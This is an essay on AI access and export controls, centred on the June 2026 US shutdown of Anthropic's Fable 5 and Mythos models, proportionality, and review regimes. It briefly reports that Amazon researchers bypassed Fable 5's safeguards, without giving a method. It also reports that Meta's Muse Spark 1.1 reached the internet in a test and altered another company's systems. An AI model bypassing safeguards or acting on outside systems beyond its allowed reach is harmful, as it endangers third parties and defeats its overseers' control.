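The American order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two models. The technology-law blog TechnoLlama, whose author has long supported open source, warned of a world in which "the model you can use depends on your passport". Governments already favour their citizens in areas such as pensions and places at public universities, so favouring them isn't always wrong.

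The main argument for national preference is that citizens owe each other duties they don't owe everyone. They pay for their government and obey its laws, and can expect it to look after them first. Anderson bases her guarantees on the obligations of citizens in a democratic state. Parfit notes that on some views of equality, only people who cooperate to produce something have a claim to an equal share of it, which leaves outsiders with no claim.

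Scarcity strengthens this argument. Anton Leicht's May 2026 essay *Cut Off* argues that access to frontier AI is zero-sum. If so, a foreign customer may take computing power that a domestic hospital needs. A government that had paid for a data centre could reasonably let its own hospitals use it first. The argument is weaker if private investors paid for the data centre, and foreign customers' money may help build the next one.

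Security is another argument for restricting foreign access, because a foreign user may be beyond the reach of the police and may work for a hostile state. Anthropic's stated fears about authoritarian governments are a strong reason to deny the most dangerous models to those governments and their armies, but a weak reason to deny them to a Norwegian hospital.

The case for equal standing begins with the fact that nobody chooses where they are born. Arneson (1999), replying to Anderson, describes the view she attacks as aiming to remove, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people suffer through no fault or choice of their own. Being born in a country with no frontier laboratory is bad luck of that kind. Parfit adds that if inequality is bad in itself, it is probably just as bad between countries as within one. The largest inequalities are between countries, so a theory of equality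 that leaves out foreigners misses most of the problem.

*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) argues that the public should have access to AI because companies train it on knowledge the public produced over centuries. The paper compares this with libraries and with patents, which expire so that everyone can use an invention. People from many countries produced that knowledge, so the argument supports foreigners' claims as much as citizens'. It doesn't entitle anyone to every ability a model has, just as public knowledge of chemistry doesn't give anyone a right to nerve gas. A useful hosted service could satisfy most of the claim.

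The two cases are easier to reconcile if we separate scarce benefits from protection against harm. A country may give its own citizens first access to computing power, just as parents may pay for their own child's education first. But parents may not let a dangerous dog run loose in the street just because only other people's children play there. Similarly, if a country allows its companies to build a model that can hack into hospitals, it owes foreign hospitals some protection from that model.

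National preference is a much better argument for reserving time on a model than for reserving what the model finds. Software repairs are the clearest example. If 400 domestic hospitals and 600 foreign ones use the same records system, sending a repair to the foreign hospitals takes almost nothing from the domestic ones. Withholding it would leave the foreign hospitals exposed for no good reason, and might also hurt the domestic ones, because an infection in one network can spread to others.

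### Allies, poorer countries and national AI systems

Allies have reason to worry even while they have access. The Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank, published a paper on this while the June order was in force. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that any country dependent on American AI now knew the United States could withhold it at will. Some might choose Chinese models instead. The Stimson Center still accepts that a temporary limit on Mythos may have been right.

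For an ally, losing access without warning may be worse than never having had it. A foreign power company that has built its security around an American model can't replace it quickly, and attackers may notice the gap. The United States could reduce this harm by promising to warn allies before cutting them off, except in emergencies, and by letting their hospitals and power companies keep a basic defensive service.

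Limits on open models would hurt poorer countries most, even if the limits applied equally, because these countries have fewer alternatives. The Stimson Center says many of them are adopting open models, which are cheaper than closed ones and easier to adapt to local languages and needs. A bank in London could switch to a hosted American model at some expense, but a clinic in rural Kenya might have to go without.

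Sharp and colleagues foresee another kind of inequality, in which governments allow foreigners only "export versions" of agents, which plan less well or act less independently than the domestic ones. An export version that refused to write exploits would limit foreigners much as Fable 5 limits the public. One that planned badly at every task would make foreign farmers and accountants less productive, and would add little security beyond what a narrower block could provide. It should be possible to tell from what an export version leaves out whether a government is protecting the country or its lead in business.

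TechnoLlama expects countries to respond by building national AI systems. China's moves towards control give them another reason to do so. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, says Reuters reported in July that China's commerce ministry had discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, up to a ban on public release. CNAS examines what such a shift would mean for countries that want AI under their own control in its analysis of the October draft, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*. If both suppliers restrict their best models, a country without a frontier laboratory can't escape dependence by switching between them.

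Building a national system is expensive, and few countries have enough chips or researchers to build frontier models. Lovén adds that governments have tended to spend such money on a favoured national company, which can then bend the policy to its own interests. A national system protects the state's independence more than its citizens', since a dissident is no freer, and may be less free, when her own government runs the model instead of an American company.

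Smaller democracies could share the cost of training a model, or keep a good open model running on public computers as a fallback. Neither model would need munitions-grade abilities to keep schools, clinics and tax offices working if a foreign supplier withdrew. A country that also built its own attack tools would bring its rivals closer to the bottom row of the table, where both sides have the model and both lose from attacks. A government that cuts off foreigners to keep such tools scarce may therefore lead more countries to build them.

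## How a democracy may impose controls, and what happened in June 2026

Governments that restrict a technology often say they are balancing liberty against security. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticised this image in "Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance" (2003), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He asked who loses liberty and who gains security. Most people may keep nearly all their liberty while a minority, such as immigrants whom the police suspect, loses a great deal, yet talk of balance suggests that everyone gives up a little liberty and becomes a little safer.

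He also asked whether giving up liberty actually makes people safer. The loss of liberty is certain even though the gain in safety is only predicted, and frightened voters may want symbolic action even if it protects nobody. Officials can also misuse new powers, which makes people less safe in one way.

The idea of trading liberty for security assumes that a country becomes more secure by accepting less liberty. Macdonald (2009) argues in *The unbalanced imagery of anti-terrorism policy* that both this idea and the image of a pair of scales are flawed. Restricting AI can reduce both liberty and security. For example, if a hospital supplier uses a model to repair its software, taking the model away reduces the supplier's liberty and may also make patients less secure.

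Supporters of strong powers can reply that security must come first, because rights are worth little to people who live in fear of attack. Waldron examines this argument in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)* (2009). Even if it is true, it doesn't justify every measure that officials take in the name of security, because a measure may not work, and people also need security against their own government.

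### Proportionality and arbitrary power

Many constitutional courts, including those of Germany and Canada, use a proportionality test, which breaks the vague idea of balance into four requirements.

1. The government must have a legitimate aim. Preventing attacks is one, but punishing a critic is not.
2. The restriction must be suitable, meaning that it helps achieve the aim.
3. It must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work about as well.
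4. Its benefits must justify its overall cost, including the cost to the people it hits hardest.

A restriction has to meet all four requirements. A ban on every chemistry question would help stop people from making nerve gas, but it would fail the third requirement if a narrower filter worked as well. Judges weigh harms against benefits last, after rejecting restrictions that don't work or that restrict more than necessary. American courts use different tests, so the proportionality test can show whether an American order was justified, but not whether it was lawful under American law.

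The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree if someone can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master may escape punishment but still has to keep the master happy. For Pettit, power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to respect the interests and opinions of the people it affects. A tax inspector who must follow published law, and whose decisions people can challenge, interferes with them without dominating them. Pettit applies the same standard to private power, such as an employer's.

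An order can pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, a proportionate order may still be arbitrary if nobody can check the official who issued it.

### How the shutdown happened

Before Fable 5 was released to the public on 9 June, American officials were already worried about who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and that the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Some news reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. According to The Washington Post, the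 National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government systems, was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about something else when he mentioned that his researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to keep quiet. At least five other companies contacted senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

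A source at Anthropic told Axios that at one o'clock on Friday, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat they didn't describe. Anthropic didn't take them down. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. By about ten o'clock, nobody could use them.

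Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement would last "until further notice". Talks had reached an impasse by the following Tuesday. On 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls, and both models began to return the next day.

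The two sides still disagree about much of this.

| | Administration officials and David Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| The launch | Anthropic knew that someone might get past the safeguards and released Fable 5 anyway | The government knew about the launch in advance and approved it |
| The bypass | It gave users the abilities of a cyber weapon | It exposed a few minor flaws, which other models could also find |
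| Anthropic's response | It brushed off the warning and refused to fix the problem | It never refused, and officials gave it no details |
| The earlier dispute with the Pentagon | It had nothing to do with the order | The order was probably a misunderstanding |

The administration's version comes mainly from unnamed officials, in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), and from posts by Sacks. One official told Fox Business that Anthropic had claimed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were not hard to reach.

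### What evidence the public has seen

The government never published its evidence. Anthropic said in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only a verbal account. According to The Executive Brief's news summary *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a White House official said that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". The NSA has not released its assessment.

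*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests by Anthropic that support the security experts' claim, made in their letter, that other models could do the same things. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Several less capable models found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions a normal defender would ask.

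The government's own testers at CAISI might have settled the dispute quickly, but Mowshowitz reports that, according to Dean Ball, they were under a stop-work order for most of it. Anthropic says CAISI eventually tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

### The legal instrument

The June restriction was an "is-informed" letter, although EFF called it an executive order. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, and the department doesn't have to consult the public first. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI ten days before the letter, but that order set up a voluntary review and expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

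Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets the department require a licence when goods might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking capabilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but knows of no precedent for using that worry to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

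It was also doubtful whether using a hosted model counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if the foreigners didn't receive the underlying technology. Officials could answer that a rival can copy a model through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay disputes this, because engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet giving the program to a foreigner inside the United States doesn't count as an export.

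Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), which he wrote before the letter became public, says export law offered a plausible basis for the order. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped people build attack tools. But that would justify blocking all foreigners only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was the point in dispute. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

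No court decided who was right. Legion LegalTech, the customer that had sued, dropped its case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The government can therefore issue a similar order again. If officials withdraw each order within a few weeks, judges may never rule on whether such orders are legal.

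### The request to OpenAI

By 25 June, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies got access at first. OpenAI submitted names and officials responded, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

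OpenAI agreed, but said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders and others who needed them. It also said that the strongest version, Sol, had found flaws in two browsers' code but hadn't built a complete working attack on its own. After more tests by CAISI, OpenAI announced on 7 July that everyone could use the models from 9 July.

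After the press reported that OpenAI had received permission, a White House official told Axios, "No such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). That may be legally accurate, but OpenAI had just watched the government force Anthropic's best models off the market. One person familiar with that case predicted that companies would no longer dare to defy the White House. On Pettit's theory, this matters even if officials never threatened OpenAI, because a company that knows officials can shut down its product at will has good reason to do what they ask.

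### Whether the June order was proportionate

The aim was legitimate if officials wanted to keep attack tools from hostile governments and criminals. Lutnick did not explain himself, which makes their motive harder to judge, but Amazon's warning is good evidence that the concern was real.

The order was less suited to that aim. If other models could do everything Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, a foreign attacker could switch models. Officials told Axios they treated Anthropic differently because no other model reached the level of Mythos. That would be a good reason if the bypass had given users Mythos-level skills, but nobody has published evidence that it did. The order made even less sense for Mythos 5, because its vetted users already had fewer safeguards and didn't need the bypass. If the officials' real concern was a Korean company, they could have restricted that company.

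The order also looks unnecessary, because officials could have told Anthropic to send every security question to an older model until it fixed the problem. People could then have kept using Fable 5 for tax advice and ordinary programming. Anthropic eventually trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Lutnick's original order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who had to wait two weeks for an exemption. Rozenshtein points out that some of them might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

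The shutdown did considerable harm. Anthropic said it had released the model to hundreds of millions of people, and defenders lost Mythos 5 at the same time. The order legally applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic's shutdown cut off Americans too. On 26 June, Lutnick restored Mythos 5 to American institutions, which left many foreign defenders still waiting, the kind of uneven burden Waldron warned about.

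The best defence of the order is that officials had to act before they knew the facts, and that they could restore access later but could not undo an attack on a bank. They had a warning from a major investor in Anthropic and, by their account, support from the NSA. Anthropic had also said for months that Mythos was too dangerous for the public. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher, as saying that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the models before they issued the order.

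This is a good argument for a short pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shutdown costs users $20 million a day, and that a serious bypass would cause attacks costing an average of $200 million a day. The shutdown is then worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that the bypass is serious. On Friday evening, officials might reasonably have thought the chance was 30%. If a few days of tests lowered it to 2%, the shutdown would prevent an average of only $4 million in damage a day and still cost $20 million.

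Officials could have run the most important test over the weekend, since GPT-5.5 was available to anyone. The case for pausing Fable 5 on Friday night is therefore reasonable, but it gets much weaker over the 18 days the controls lasted, and it never applied well to Mythos 5. The NSA may have had secret evidence that would change this judgment. If so, officials could have shown it to a judge or to members of Congress with security clearance.

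On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for much of this information. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what tests the department had relied on, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would end the restriction. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting. A company should be able to get answers to such questions before it loses its product or, in an emergency, within days afterward.

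By Pettit's standard, the way the restriction ended was almost as bad as the way it began. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved institutions "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A hospital had no published criteria to meet to get on the list, and no right to stay on it once approved.

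### The charge of retaliation

Anthropic had been in conflict with the administration since early in the year. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but the company wanted its contract to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. In early March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred military contractors from using its models in their Pentagon work. No American company had received that label before.

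EFF, which filed a brief supporting Anthropic, says the Pentagon was unconstitutionally punishing the company for speaking out. It accused the administration of singling out Anthropic again with the June export order, but left open whether officials wanted to punish the company or were misguided.

Some evidence suggests that the order was meant to punish Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, welcomed it as proof that he had been right to drop the company. Officials complained to reporters about Anthropic's attitude, and they left other strong models alone. But a hostile official may still have a real security concern. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier dispute, Amazon had no obvious reason to help punish a company it partly owned, and the request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. The evidence is too mixed to prove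 retaliation in June. Officials should have to give reasons for such orders, because the same letter could have been sent out of honest concern or spite.

The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's actions. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

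The September ruling strengthens the government's position when it chooses its own suppliers. A general may have good reason to avoid a system that its maker can alter. But choosing suppliers is a much narrower power than stopping everyone else from using a system, and the judges were not ruling on the June order. The ruling also leaves companies with a difficult choice, because one that refuses to let the military use its models for surveillance could lose government business. Other companies may then give in quietly, and the public may never learn what they agreed to.

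### The voluntary review and the gap for open weights

Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set out the procedure that officials now use. The director of the NSA uses secret tests to help decide which models are strong enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order creates no legal rights, so nobody can sue to enforce it.

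Fortune (2026) reports that the White House didn't publish the detailed framework it agreed with the companies in August, so outsiders don't know the thresholds or who the trusted partners are. Keeping the tests secret is defensible because attackers could learn from them. It is harder to justify withholding how long a review may last or how a company can object to the result.

The framework also leaves out open models and doesn't clearly define how dangerous or capable a closed model must be to be covered, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Open models are left out partly because many of the strongest come from China. A source told Axios that the scheme works because American companies want to stay on good terms with the government, which Chinese companies don't care about.

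That doesn't explain why the scheme leaves out American open models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta could still withdraw, would qualify for review under the framework, but 1.2 would not, even though nobody could recall its weights after publication.

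MacCarthy blames the gap partly on a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against a ban on Chinese models. He also opposes the ban, but thinks the campaign won too much. He proposes testing open models before release and barring hosting sites and cloud companies from carrying any that fail, which would hinder casual criminals more than foreign intelligence services. His argument that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models is less convincing, because the developer can notice the attempt and close the account.

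The exclusion gets the risks backwards, and it gives developers a reason to publish weights, since that way they can avoid the review.

### Europe's rules and the bills in Congress

The European Union's controls on AI are compulsory. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The law exempts open models from some requirements unless they have what it calls systemic risk. It presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, though the developer can argue otherwise.

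| | Letter of June 2026 | American voluntary review | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The commerce secretary | The NSA picks the models, and companies choose whether to take part | The European Commission |
| Published standard | None | None | Yes, in the law |
| Open weights | Not affected | Excluded | Included if the risk is systemic |
| Power to stop access | Yes | Not formally | Yes, within the EU |
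| Outside check | A lawsuit, which no judge decided | None in the order | EU courts |

The European system is less arbitrary by Pettit's standard, because developers can read the rules and challenge decisions in court. It is not clearly better at preventing attacks. A limit based on training compute is a poor measure of whether a model can hack. The Commission can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, and it would have trouble enforcing a fine against a foreign developer with no business in Europe.

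Congress has considered several partial solutions. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' remote use of restricted technology. The act would have given the June order a firmer legal basis, but clear legal authority doesn't ensure that officials use it fairly. Another bill would require reports of AI incidents. The draft Great American AI Act, by a Republican and a Democrat, is close to Ball's plan for auditing laboratories. By August it had stalled over its three-year block on conflicting state laws, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), which sells AI services.

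The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that haven't become law by then will lapse. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but Trump could still veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses.

A new law probably can't create a fully independent regulator. In June, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss the heads of agencies that make and enforce rules, other than the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz quotes Ben Rossen's conclusion that if a commission had power to license or pause AI models, Congress could no longer protect its leaders from dismissal. The president could then remove a regulator who refused to favour a company friendly to him.

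Judges are harder to remove than regulators, so they could provide much of the independence a regulator would lack. Congress could let officials pause a model for 72 hours if they named the dangerous ability and gave the developer their evidence, and require a judge's approval for a longer pause. Under such a rule, Lutnick would have had to make his case to a judge by Monday evening. The same law could cover open models before release, with the safeguards Vagle proposes for licensing weights. Anthropic has asked for a power to block unsafe models under a "transparent, fair, clear" legal process. Such a law would bind its competitors too, but that is not a reason to reject it.

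### Private gatekeepers and a public option

Rules for officials would not limit what companies can do. Anthropic decided to give Mythos to about 50 organisations that were not on the government's approved list. It may have chosen well, but a mistake could have harmed people who had no say in the decision. The government has a good claim to review such choices, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive.

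Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms is a different kind of private decision. A supplier that turns down a contract doesn't dominate the army, which can buy from someone else. If only one company could provide a tool the army needed, its refusal would give it power over an elected government. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, points out in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the administration wants to prevent any company from disabling AI that soldiers depend on. In one evening in June, the government itself caused civilians to lose AI they depended on.

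Bruce Schneier favours a public option, meaning AI that public institutions build and run alongside commercial AI. Swiss public universities released a model of this kind, Apertus, in 2025, with its weights and training methods open to inspection. A public model would give people an alternative if a company raised its prices or withdrew a service, and it wouldn't need munitions-grade skills to help them with school work or a benefits claim. But a public model that could compete with the best private ones would be very expensive. The officials in charge could also restrict it or use it to watch people, so the public would need the same rights against them as against Lutnick.

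A public service might be most useful for defence. Trump's June order told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It also told them to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws, check them and distribute repairs. If that works, a hospital could benefit from a munitions-grade model without running one or persuading Anthropic to give it access. The hospital should be able to appeal to a court if officials drop it from the programme.
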